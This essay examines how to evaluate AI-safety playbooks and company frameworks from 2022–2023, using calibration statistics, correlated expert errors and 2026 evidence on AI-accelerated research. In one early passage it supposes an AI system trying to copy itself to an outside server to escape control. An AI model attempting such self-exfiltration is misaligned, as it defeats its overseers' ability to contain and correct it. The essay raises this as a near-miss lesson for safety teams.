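Historians and detectives often reason this way, and political scientists call it process tracing. It works because a claim about causes has consequences at each step between cause and effect, and an investigator can check those steps without rerunning history. It is especially good at ruling things out. For example, a test that nobody ran can't have prevented an accident, and a rule that a company adopted in June can't have caused a decision it made in May. If thieves steal a model from a company that had fully followed a playbook's security advice, that advice was not enough to prevent theft. One clear case can also refute a claim that something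 is impossible, such as the claim that an AI system can't deceive its testers.

None of this shows how large an effect is. The investigator with the email can be fairly sure that a standard delayed one release, but she doesn't know whether the delay made a catastrophe less likely, or by how much. She also needs access to the emails, which companies have reasons to keep private. It may take a lawsuit or an official inquiry to bring them out.

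Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. If an AI system tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails only because an engineer happened to change a password that morning, the attempt is good evidence of danger, and a safety team would be foolish to treat it as a success. The difficulty fits the outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's experiments, since people who judge by results will see only that nothing bad happened.

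Several interpretations of one event may also pass every check. A supporter of strict standards could treat the failed escape as proof that companies need more rules, while a sceptic could point out that the company followed its rules and was saved by luck. March and colleagues recognise that organisations have to balance agreeing on an interpretation against getting it right, and they don't promise that the methods they observed reliably achieve either.

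A grader who imagines what would have happened without a playbook has to rely on her own beliefs about how AI develops and how companies behave. If she shares the author's beliefs, she will probably conclude that he was right. Imagined histories are still the most tempting of the three methods here, because they seem to supply the missing half of Holland's comparison.

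## How little a handful of documents can show

A grader could partly make up for having only one history by scoring claims about the next few years instead of the final outcome, but would need many claims from each of dozens of authors. There are far fewer playbooks than that, and ten or so claims from each would reveal little even under ideal conditions.

### Counting the playbooks of 2022 and 2023

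Counting playbooks requires a rule for which documents qualify. Suppose a document qualifies if it came out in 2022 or 2023, deals with serious risks from the most advanced AI, and sets out actions in several areas, such as research, testing and security. Its publisher must also present those actions as good practice or promise to take them.

Six well-known documents meet this rule, and Karnofsky wrote three of them. He posted the Magma essay in August 2022, *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* in February 2023, and *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* in June 2023. The February piece, published on his blog, Cold Takes, is the closest of the three to a checklist. He wanted companies to prioritize alignment research, security and safety standards, to avoid hype, and to prepare for decisions that would cost them money, for example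 by choosing investors who would accept them.

The next two documents are the first company frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), in effect from 19 September, sorts AI systems into safety levels loosely modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause if its systems became more capable than its safety measures allowed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, rates models from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. Under it, OpenAI may release a model only if it rates medium or lower with safeguards in place, and must stop developing any model that still rates critical.

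The sixth is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, just before an international summit on AI safety. It describes nine processes, from testing models to checking their training data.

Other reasonable rules give quite different totals. From the fourth row of this table on, each rule adds documents to the row above.

| Rule | Number of documents |
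|---|---|
| Count each publisher once | 4 |
| Require the publisher to endorse the whole list | 5 |
| The rule above | 6 |
| Add two essays by Karnofsky from 2022 on when and how to deploy AI | 8 |
| Add the safety policies that seven companies wrote for the summit | 15 |
| Add six more documents from a 2023 reading list | 21 |

The second row leaves out the UK document, which the UK government called a "potential menu" of measures. The government did not recommend any particular combination and warned that some measures might prove infeasible or undesirable. It had also asked leading companies for the seven policies in the fifth row, which came out on the same day as the UK document. Two of these are by Anthropic and OpenAI, so a grader might treat them as versions of documents she has already counted.

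The reading list comes from Stein-Perlman's *Ideas for AI labs* (2023), and one of the six documents it adds is a survey that narrowly fails the original rule. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts how much they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 replied. About 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. The survey reports other people's recommendations, but so does much of the UK document, so a grader could fairly include both or neither.

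No sensible rule for which documents to count would yield hundreds of them. AI Impacts' *My favorite AI governance research this year so far* says that before the survey it discusses, there wasn't really a list of good actions for AI companies across several areas, apart from a few short ones. Few companies were in a position to write a framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* suggested that only developers above a certain scale of computing needed one, and noted that only a handful came close to that scale.

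The number has grown since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. The newer frameworks provide no evidence of how good anyone's judgement was in 2022, and there has been less time to test them.

### Which documents get graded

Nobody is likely to grade all 21. Reviewers choose documents they have heard of, and often have practical reasons for leaving others out. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* skipped the document from Inflection, a smaller AI company, because it was a late addition. Stein-Perlman ordered parts of his list by a mix of relevance, quality and influence, and said he had not read everything on it. The list was current to 9 July 2023 but omits Karnofsky's playbook from the month before. Even the widest rule in the table misses documents such as Ryan Greenblatt's *A Plan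 for Technical AI Safety with Current Science* (2023), which *What AI companies should do* later described as detailed but out of date.

Selecting documents by fame is most misleading when they became famous for being right. Suppose 21 authors each make ten claims and decide every one by tossing a coin. Each author has only about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right, but there is about a 69% chance that at least one of them will. If readers remember only that author, they will see an impressive record that is due entirely to luck.

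Some documents are famous because of who published them. Karnofsky was already well known as a funder, and Anthropic and OpenAI were among the most prominent AI companies. Their fame in 2023 could not have depended on how their claims later turned out, but the attention a document receives now may depend on that. A grader who picks her sample today can't easily separate these two sources of attention. She would do better to write down her selection rule and search for every document that meets it before she checks any claims.

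### Ten claims in the best case

Suppose, generously, that one of these authors had made ten clear claims, given each a 70% chance, and seen all ten resolve. Suppose also that the claims were independent, although in practice one mistaken assumption could make several of them false. If eight came true, that result would not show whether the author was well calibrated or underconfident.

The usual answer is a 95% confidence interval for the true rate, the share of such claims that would come true in the long run. One standard method finds the lowest and highest rates that fit the result reasonably well, which here are about 44% and 97%. At a true rate of 44%, the author would get eight or more right only 2.5% of the time, and at 97% she would get eight or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. The interval covers both authors whose "70%" claims fail more often than not and authors who are almost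 never wrong.

Even a perfect score of ten out of ten gives an interval from 69% to 100%, which just includes 70%. If the 80% success rate held over 50 claims, the interval would run from 66% to 90%. Over 100 claims, it would run from 71% to 87%, and a grader could rule out 70% by only one percentage point.

A small sample also makes bad forecasters hard to catch. If a grader calls an author overconfident when four or fewer of ten claims made with 70% confidence come true, she will wrongly flag a perfectly calibrated author about 5% of the time, which is a conventional error rate. But if each claim actually had only a 50% chance of coming true, she would detect the overconfidence only 38% of the time.

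All of these figures are for claims with the same stated probability. A full calibration table has a row for each of several probabilities, so it would need several times as many claims. The real documents contain almost no claims with usable probabilities. In his advice to AI companies, Karnofsky gave only a lower bound, calling transformative AI within ten years "at least 10% likely". Anthropic expected its guesses about higher safety levels to look little like the final version, and OpenAI called its risk thresholds speculative, but neither put a number on these doubts.

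### A perfect forecaster against noisy ones

Readers may care less about an author's calibration than about which of two authors to believe. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Nikos Bosse, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, simulated events to find out how many questions it takes to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. Because the events were simulated, he knew their true probabilities, which nobody knows in real life.

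He drew 1,000 probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and simulated one event for each, which happened with that probability. A perfect forecaster reported the true probability every time. Four others reported it with random error, each with more than the last.

Bosse did not add the error directly to the percentages, because moving from 94.5% to 99.5% is a far bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 55%. He added it to the logarithm of the odds instead:

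Noisy log odds = log(p / (1 − p)) + random error

Here p is the true probability. The error came from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, depending on the forecaster. An error of 0.5 raises 50% to about 62%, but 95% to only about 97%. The forecaster with a standard deviation of 0.5 was off by 6.5 percentage points on average.

He then graded everyone with the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is lower for better forecasts. The perfect forecaster averaged 0.501 and the noisiest 0.581. Even perfect forecasts score well above zero because the events are uncertain.

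The last step was a paired t-test. For each question, it takes the difference d between the two forecasters' scores, and then compares the average difference with how much the differences vary:

t = (average of d) / (standard deviation of d / √n)

Here n is the number of questions. The result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce a t at least this far from zero less than 5% of the time. Bosse ran the whole procedure 1,000 times and tried different numbers of questions.

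With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, the test found a significant difference less than half the time. When the winner was simply the forecaster with the better average score over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of contests, and the forecaster with half as much noise did so in about 24%.

Commenters on the post asked whether another test could do better, and Bosse couldn't think of one. When the worse forecaster has the better score, as happened in up to a quarter of those contests, no test of the scores can reliably show that it was luck.

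One commenter offered a simpler example that extends easily to smaller samples. Two forecasters predict events that each have a 45% chance of happening. One correctly says 45% every time, and the other says 55%. The worse forecaster gets the better score whenever more than half the events happen. This happens 8% of the time with 201 events, 24% with 51, and 37% with 11, which is closer to the number a playbook might offer.

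Comparing real playbooks would be even harder. Bosse's forecasters all answered the same questions, so a difficult question worsened everyone's score and mostly cancelled out when he took the difference between their scores. Karnofsky and Anthropic made different claims, so whichever has the better score may have chosen easier ones.

### Starting from an opinion

A Bayesian statistician might object that this demands too much. She doesn't need a significant result, because she can start with an opinion, called a prior, and adjust it after each claim, if only a little.

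That is true, but with ten claims the result depends heavily on where she started. A convenient way to express a prior about a success rate is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) treats the reader as if she had already seen a successes and b failures. Her estimate after seeing more claims is:

New estimate = (a + successes) / (a + b + number of claims)

Consider three readers of the same author.

| Reader | Before any claims | After 8 of 10 come true | After 80 of 100 come true |
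|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| Believer, Beta(16, 4) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Firm sceptic, Beta(50, 50) | 50% | 53% | 65% |

After ten claims, the sceptic and the believer are still 15 percentage points apart, though both have done the arithmetic correctly. The believer's prior counts for twice as much as the ten claims, and the firm sceptic's counts for ten times as much. After 100 claims the first two readers nearly agree, but no playbook has supplied anything like 100 independent claims with outcomes. The readers also can't settle their dispute by looking up how often similar authors have been right, because those records are just as short.

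With the Bayesian approach, ten claims are enough to answer a crude question. Eight successes in ten are about seven times as likely if the author's true success rate is 80% as they are if it is 50%, which is fair evidence that she does better than chance. But they are only 1.3 times as likely at 80% as at 70%, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the claims she rates at 70% come true 70% of the time.

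### Differences too small to matter

A commenter on Bosse's post suggested that if 100 questions can't show which of two forecasters is better, the difference may not matter. Bosse replied that being consistently off by ten percentage points does matter, and that standard tests have trouble detecting even that.

The commenter has a point about long contests, but it doesn't apply to short ones. Ten claims would usually be too few to expose an author whose 70% claims came true only half the time, which is a large gap. When a test is this weak, finding no gap is no reason to think the gap is small.

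Whether a small gap matters also depends on the decision. The earlier precaution, which costs $1 and prevents a $100 loss, is worth buying if the risk is above 1%. If one author puts the risk at 5% and another at 15%, a reader should buy it whichever author she trusts. If they say 0.5% and 1.5%, the gap is only one percentage point, but her decision depends on who is right. She would also struggle to find out, because even if the true risk is 1.5%, there is a 22% chance that 100 independent cases will pass without a loss.

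Playbook authors who disagree widely about the danger can all sensibly recommend hiring good security staff. Halting development for a year is a far greater sacrifice, so an author who puts the danger at 15% might favour it while one who puts it at 5% opposes it. A reader would then need to know which of them to believe.

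## Shared errors among authors from one community

The calculations for 21 authors and for ten claims treated each author and each claim as separate evidence. But playbook authors read the same papers, talk to one another and often work for the same few organisations. Their errors are therefore likely to be correlated, meaning that they tend to make mistakes together because they rely on the same sources or assumptions. If one person persuaded six authors to recommend the same precaution, their six documents give a reader little more than one opinion.

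### How many independent authors a group is worth

A correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how far two authors' errors go together. It is 0 if one author's error provides no information about the other's, and 1 if they always err in the same direction and to the same degree. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the group's effective sample size. For n equally accurate sources, with the same correlation between every pair, it is:

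Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula for effective sample size is derived from the precision of an average. Suppose n authors estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ². If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has error variance σ²/n. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent authors whose average would be equally precise.

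| Number of authors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 21 | 21 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit for any number | None | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Authors whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth at most 1/ρ independent authors, however many there are, because averaging cancels the mistakes they make separately but not the ones they share. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) arrives at the same limit for experts who state probabilities. At a correlation of 0.5, an eleventh author adds only about 0.015 of an independent one, and any number of such authors is worth less than two independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, call it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

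Nobody has measured ρ for playbook authors. In other fields, correlations between experts can be high. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites values of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The formula needs the correlation between experts' errors, and these figures may partly reflect accuracy, because experts who are all close to the truth will also be close to one another.

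Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined errors directly, using studies from Delft University of Technology in which panels of experts had answered some questions with known answers. For each of these questions, they recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was too high or too low. They then tested whether the experts' patterns of highs and lows were more alike than would be expected by chance if the experts were independent. They rejected independence in about half the panels, and remarked that many people would have expected stronger signs of dependence.

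Their own table suggests that many panels had too few questions for the test to detect dependence. The test rejected independence in 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 known answers, and in none of the 12 panels with fewer than 14. Eight experts on one panel estimated how material from a nuclear accident would disperse, with an average correlation of about 0.55. At that level, eight experts provide less information than two independent ones.

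### How playbook authors come to share errors

Broomell and Budescu list the usual causes of correlation as shared data, similar training and open discussion. In their model, each expert forms an opinion by taking a weighted average of several pieces of evidence, with some random error. The correlation between experts' opinions depends especially on the correlation between the pieces of evidence. If two experts make no random errors and each relies on a different piece of evidence, a correlation of 0.8 between the two pieces produces a correlation of 0.8 between their opinions. Two playbook authors could therefore cite different papers and still share an error if both papers used the same data.

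These authors also talk to one another. Karnofsky's Magma essay draws on conversations with Christiano, Shulman and Cotra, and he took the company's name and the background assumptions about its training methods from Cotra. Christiano helped Cotra with her forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about that forecast. Agreement among Karnofsky, Cotra and Christiano should therefore count as fewer than three separate opinions.

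Deference has a similar effect, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) shows how to calculate it. In its model, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise decides independently. Two voters share the leader's mistake only if both copy, which happens with probability π², so the correlation between them is about π² if everyone is equally accurate. Ten authors who defer to the same person half the time have a correlation of 0.25 and count as about three independent authors. If they defer 70% of the time, they count as fewer than two.

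Many people in the field also share an employer. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective on the strategy that many AI safety researchers followed in 2024, argues that the community has largely gone "all-in" on Anthropic and lost its independence. Its author believes that Anthropic employed more of the field's talent than any other organisation in 2024, and most of it by 2026. One reader called this claim exaggerated, since many safety organisations are separate from Anthropic. Colleagues at one company see the same unpublished results and have the same financial reason to hope that its approach works. A shared employer is more of a concern for recent playbooks than for those of 2022 and 2023.

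There is less evidence about funders. Karnofsky co-founded one of the field's largest funders, and a commenter on *How the AI Safety Community Can Counter Safety Washing* complained that a Meta co-founder largely pays for the forum hosting the discussion. Neither point shows that anyone changed a view for money.

Selection may be the hardest cause of shared errors to remove. People who think an AI catastrophe is absurd seldom write playbooks for preventing one. Those who join the field have usually found the same few arguments convincing, so if those arguments have a subtle flaw, most of the authors have missed it. They would still share that error if they stopped communicating.

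### An estimate that several people inherited

Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, contains a well-documented example of a shared error. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons such as the human brain, and how quickly developers would get access to that much. She expected part of the growth to come from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same result with less computation. Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that she put this progress at 30% a year, when it was about 200%.

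Cotra's main source was a single paper by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much computation six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. The amount halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 68% a year. Cotra knew of only one other systematic study. She had not examined it in detail and relied on Christiano's reading that computation needs halved every 13 to 36 months. She then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than on such narrow, well-defined tasks.

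The paper accounts for only part of the error, and Cotra's own adjustment made the error worse. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced systems still had much more room to improve.

With some smaller errors in the same direction, the forecast had effective computation growing 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. If those rates held, a trillionfold increase would take about 22 years instead of 12. Cotra was luckier with her estimates of how much computation transformative AI would need. Some were probably far too high and others far too low, but Alexander finds that they roughly cancelled out.

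Other people relied on the forecast. Tom Davidson published an updated version in 2023 that also badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, called Bio Anchors "the biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timing, which implies that he also deferred to people he trusted. His median date for transformative AI was then around 2060. A grader who marked down Cotra, Davidson and Karnofsky separately for expecting slow progress would count much the same mistake three times.

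People who relied on the same source did not all reach the same conclusion. Karnofsky knew several people who had drawn on the same report and expected transformative AI within 15 years. The error also has little direct effect on his Magma essay, which assumes an early arrival for the sake of argument. It could still have affected which plays looked attractive, because slow work such as building voluntary standards makes more sense to someone who expects to have decades.

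Readers could have spotted the weakness at the time. Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed this out and noted that the estimate depended on one paper about image classifiers. He was more interested in an objection about computer hardware, which Alexander thinks has mattered much less.

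### What agreement among 51 experts shows

The best-known agreement in the field comes from the survey by Schuett and colleagues, in which about 98% of respondents backed each of the most popular practices. Across all 50 statements, only 4.5% of ratings expressed disagreement.

If the 51 respondents had formed their views independently, their agreement would be strong evidence. If their answers had a correlation of 0.2, however, they would provide less evidence than five independent experts, and at 0.5 less than two. Schuett and colleagues give several reasons to expect some correlation. They chose whom to invite, and concede that they probably favoured experts they knew. Twenty-five respondents worked at AI companies. Some of the statements described things those companies already did or planned to do, and company staff agreed with the list more strongly overall than academics or people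 from civil society did. During the survey period, 21 people also attended an online workshop on how such practices could be created and implemented.

Near-unanimity is much less reassuring when errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong together on about one question in 20 million. This rises to about one in 2,000 at a correlation of 0.2 and one in 66 at 0.5. When all 14 agree, they are wrong about one time in 140,000 if they are independent, but about 7% of the time at a correlation of 0.5. These correlations apply to a hidden score that determines whether each adviser is right, so they are not quite comparable with those in the table.

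The list was also easy to agree with. Schuett and colleagues suspect that its abstract wording raised agreement, though they consider broad support a useful starting point for more detailed standards. Most respondents thought companies should pause development after detecting dangerous capabilities, but they didn't have to decide which capabilities were dangerous enough or how long the pause should last. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Nobody asked them for reasons, so a reader can't check whether the 51 respondents had several good arguments or all had the same one.

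The survey is good evidence of which practices specialists were willing to endorse in 2023, and a company that followed none of the recommended practices could hardly claim that specialists were divided. But it offers little evidence that the practices prevent catastrophes, because none of the 51 specialists had been able to observe whether they do.

### Many claims in one document

Claims within one playbook can be correlated too, and the same formula applies. Karnofsky's ideas about voluntary standards, audits and government enforcement all assume that someone can recognise a dangerous AI system by testing it. If that is impossible, several claims fail at once. Ten claims with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones.

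Suppose a perfectly calibrated author gives each of ten claims a 70% chance. Half the time, the claims all depend on one assumption and are true or false together. Otherwise they are independent, so the correlation between any two claims is 0.5 overall. She has about a 15% chance of getting all ten wrong and a 36% chance of getting all ten right. If the claims were always independent, those chances would be about six in a million and 3%. A grader who overlooked the shared assumption would attribute either result to her judgement.

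Adding more documents helps less than it seems. Suppose six playbooks make ten claims each, with a correlation of 0.5 between claims in the same playbook and 0.2 between claims in different ones. The 60 claims then provide about as much information as four independent claims.

People who design forecasting tests try to avoid correlated questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) wanted their 1,499 generated questions to be diverse, partly because correlated questions weaken a test's statistical power. They sampled pairs of questions on the same topic and had an AI model compare them, and it rated 70% of the pairs as completely different. Playbook authors, by contrast, reasonably choose claims that support one another.

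### Agreement based on good evidence

Experts may agree because they are right. Ten doctors who diagnose a broken leg from the same X-ray have relied on one source, but it is an excellent source, and asking an eleventh doctor who hasn't seen it would not help. Kallen and Cooke found no significant relation between how dependent a panel's experts were and how well calibrated they were. Correlated authors are therefore not necessarily bad ones, but a reader learns less from their number and has to judge their shared source for herself.

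Published reasons make shared evidence easier to identify. *Tell Me Why* (2025) models experts who give forecasts one after another. If they don't explain their forecasts, the expert in position t must weight everyone's evidence by only 1 / (1 + (t − 1)ρ), the same discount as in Clemen and Winkler's formula. When the experts give reasons, she can separate new evidence from evidence she has already counted. Playbooks usually include their reasons, and a reader can follow the citations as Nostalgebraist did. Private conversations such as Karnofsky's are harder to trace.

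### Disagreement inside the field

Another reply is that people who work on AI safety disagree constantly. The 2024 strategy assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon and that researchers would need help from AI systems to solve alignment. But a commenter on *Have we already lost?* called this strategy the plan of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field. Gabriel Alfour, who came up with a rival plan at the campaign group ControlAI, disputes a different assumption. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) complains that most AI policy organisations act as though persuasion were the main obstacle, when most policymakers have never heard of the danger. A commenter on Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* doubted that anything like a single safety plan could exist.

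Collman, Rogero and Brewer dissent in more detail in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All three are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster if anyone builds it with current understanding. They argue that established industries assume they have missed something important and leave a margin for it, while the AI companies plan mainly for dangers they can already name. None of the five frameworks provides for assigning probabilities, and none adequately allows for tests that miss a dangerous ability.

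This is real disagreement, and it lowers ρ on the questions in dispute. But the critique is also evidence that five companies left out the same things. Collman and colleagues suspect that commercial pressure is the cause, because an honest estimate of the total risk could frighten off investors. Companies that share this incentive could make the same mistake without copying one another.

The critics and their targets also share some beliefs. Karnofsky, Alfour and the MIRI authors disagree about what to do, but they all think that AI could cause a catastrophe, and if that belief is wrong, they are all wrong. When such different people agree on a practical measure, their agreement counts for more than another endorsement from a like-minded company. For example, Collman and colleagues applaud Anthropic for recognising that it must protect its models from theft, and protecting models from theft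 is also one of Karnofsky's four plays.

### Why nobody can look up the correlation

Every figure for effective sample size depends on ρ, which a grader can estimate only by comparing authors' errors on many questions with known outcomes. If two authors' errors on ten resolved questions have a correlation of 0.5, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. The effective sample size for ten authors would be ten if ρ were zero, but little more than one if ρ were 0.9.

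Allowing for more complicated patterns of dependence makes this much worse. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) finds that the number of past cases needed to combine experts almost perfectly can grow exponentially with the number of experts. If the experts are known to be independent, the number of cases has an upper bound that doesn't depend on how many experts there are. In practice, even a fair number of known answers may not be enough. Kallen and Cooke had 23 for the panel on nuclear accidents, but when they tried to correct for dependence using the average correlation of 0.55, the result was much worse calibrated than a combination that gave every expert equal weight.

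The confidence interval also assumes that the ten questions are independent. To check that, a grader would need to know how often such questions turn out the same way, which again requires repeated outcomes. Until she has them, she can only choose a plausible range for ρ by working out who relied on whom. If she thinks ρ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the six playbooks of 2022 and 2023 count as between one and three independent ones.

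## Advice for a period that may not have begun

Much of the advice in AI safety playbooks takes the form "if this happens, do that". OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, requires the company to stop developing any model that still rates critical with safeguards in place. Nobody can see whether such an instruction works until its condition is met, so a grader could not score this advice yet, even knowing exactly how far playbook authors share their errors.

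A grader should give a conditional instruction neither credit nor blame until its trigger occurs, just as bookmakers return the stakes when a match is called off. In formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. A grader who followed that rule would credit authors with every instruction whose trigger never came, and an author could build a perfect record by giving advice only for impossible situations.

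Some triggers have not occurred yet, such as the arrival of systems far beyond human ability, and a grader should record the advice about them as open. Other triggers will never occur. If the leading companies stay level, for example, nobody will test Karnofsky's advice for a careful company with a lead of several months. Good advice can also prevent a trigger. If strong security stops anyone from stealing a model, nobody will find out whether the company's plan for responding to a theft would have worked. Few clauses have an expiry date, so a grader usually can't tell whether a trigger is late or will never occur.

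People may also disagree about whether a trigger has occurred. This causes the most trouble, because two graders can agree on nearly all the facts and still score an author differently. Authors wrote much of their advice for the pre-transformative period, the months or years just before transformative AI, so the dispute that affects the most advice is whether that period has begun.

### Bowman's three chapters

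Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, organised *The Checklist* (2024) around stages of this kind, with three chapters based on how capable a company's best models are. It gives his own view of what Anthropic or a similar company would need to do, and he stressed that it did not commit Anthropic to anything.

Chapter 1, on preparation, lasts until those models start to count as transformative AI, which Bowman defines roughly as AI that could replace a human in any job suited to remote work, including AI research. Karnofsky's main definition concerns how much AI changes the world, so a system could meet Bowman's definition well before it met Karnofsky's. The chapter's 19 goals include aligning early transformative systems well enough to get useful work from them, securing models against theft, and being ready to pause. In September 2024, Bowman told readers that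 they were in this chapter.

In Chapter 2, AI systems do much of the safety research. Its six goals include protecting models against the most capable state attackers, assessing every significant advance for danger, and solving alignment for systems far beyond human ability. Chapter 3 begins when the best models are broadly superhuman. It has no goals, because Bowman expected a company to have made its most important decisions by then.

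Bowman predicted that Chapter 2 would probably arrive "gradually and somewhat ambiguously", and he took his list of goals more seriously than the division into chapters. A company could also fit his description of Chapter 2 without meeting his definition, because the definition requires AI that can replace human researchers, while the description mentions only AI that greatly speeds up their work.

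The pre-transformative period is even harder to date, because it is defined by the event that ends it. 2026 was probably part of the period if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but probably not if it arrives in 2045. Karnofsky's Magma story avoids this difficulty by starting when a company has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. But outsiders can rarely observe what a company expects, and the company could be mistaken.

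### The evidence from inside the companies

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour.

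Anthropic published its own measure the same month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a human supervises.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, was already "starting to happen". He added that it was not yet fully autonomous, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

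The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

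Much of the same evidence shows that AI can't yet replace human researchers. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Anthropic said publicly that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company had measured. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as wanting to gain a year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability", so he believed they had not yet reached that point.

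Transformative AI, as Bowman defines it, had not arrived by late 2026, although research was speeding up much as he expected in Chapter 2. Whether these are the last months or years before it arrives depends mainly on whether the acceleration continues.

Bottlenecks could slow it down. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall effect is:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

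If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times as fast, because the other 20% would still take humans as long as before. Human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The formula also shows how staff could feel a much larger effect than the benchmarks suggest. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go only twice as fast. The employees may also have overestimated their gains. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's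 research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year. That is a serious reason to think the period has begun, but outsiders can't check it properly. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

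### A threshold of two

Anthropic has set itself a more precise trigger, which is AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. Estimates of the speedup fell almost exactly at the threshold, so even a numerical trigger leaves room for dispute about whether it has been met.

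In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Mowshowitz, the system card (a safety report) published in September for its model Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. METR analysed Anthropic's private numbers and got 1.97, but the uncertainty in that estimate is far larger than its distance from 2. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company stated soon afterwards, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it had, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

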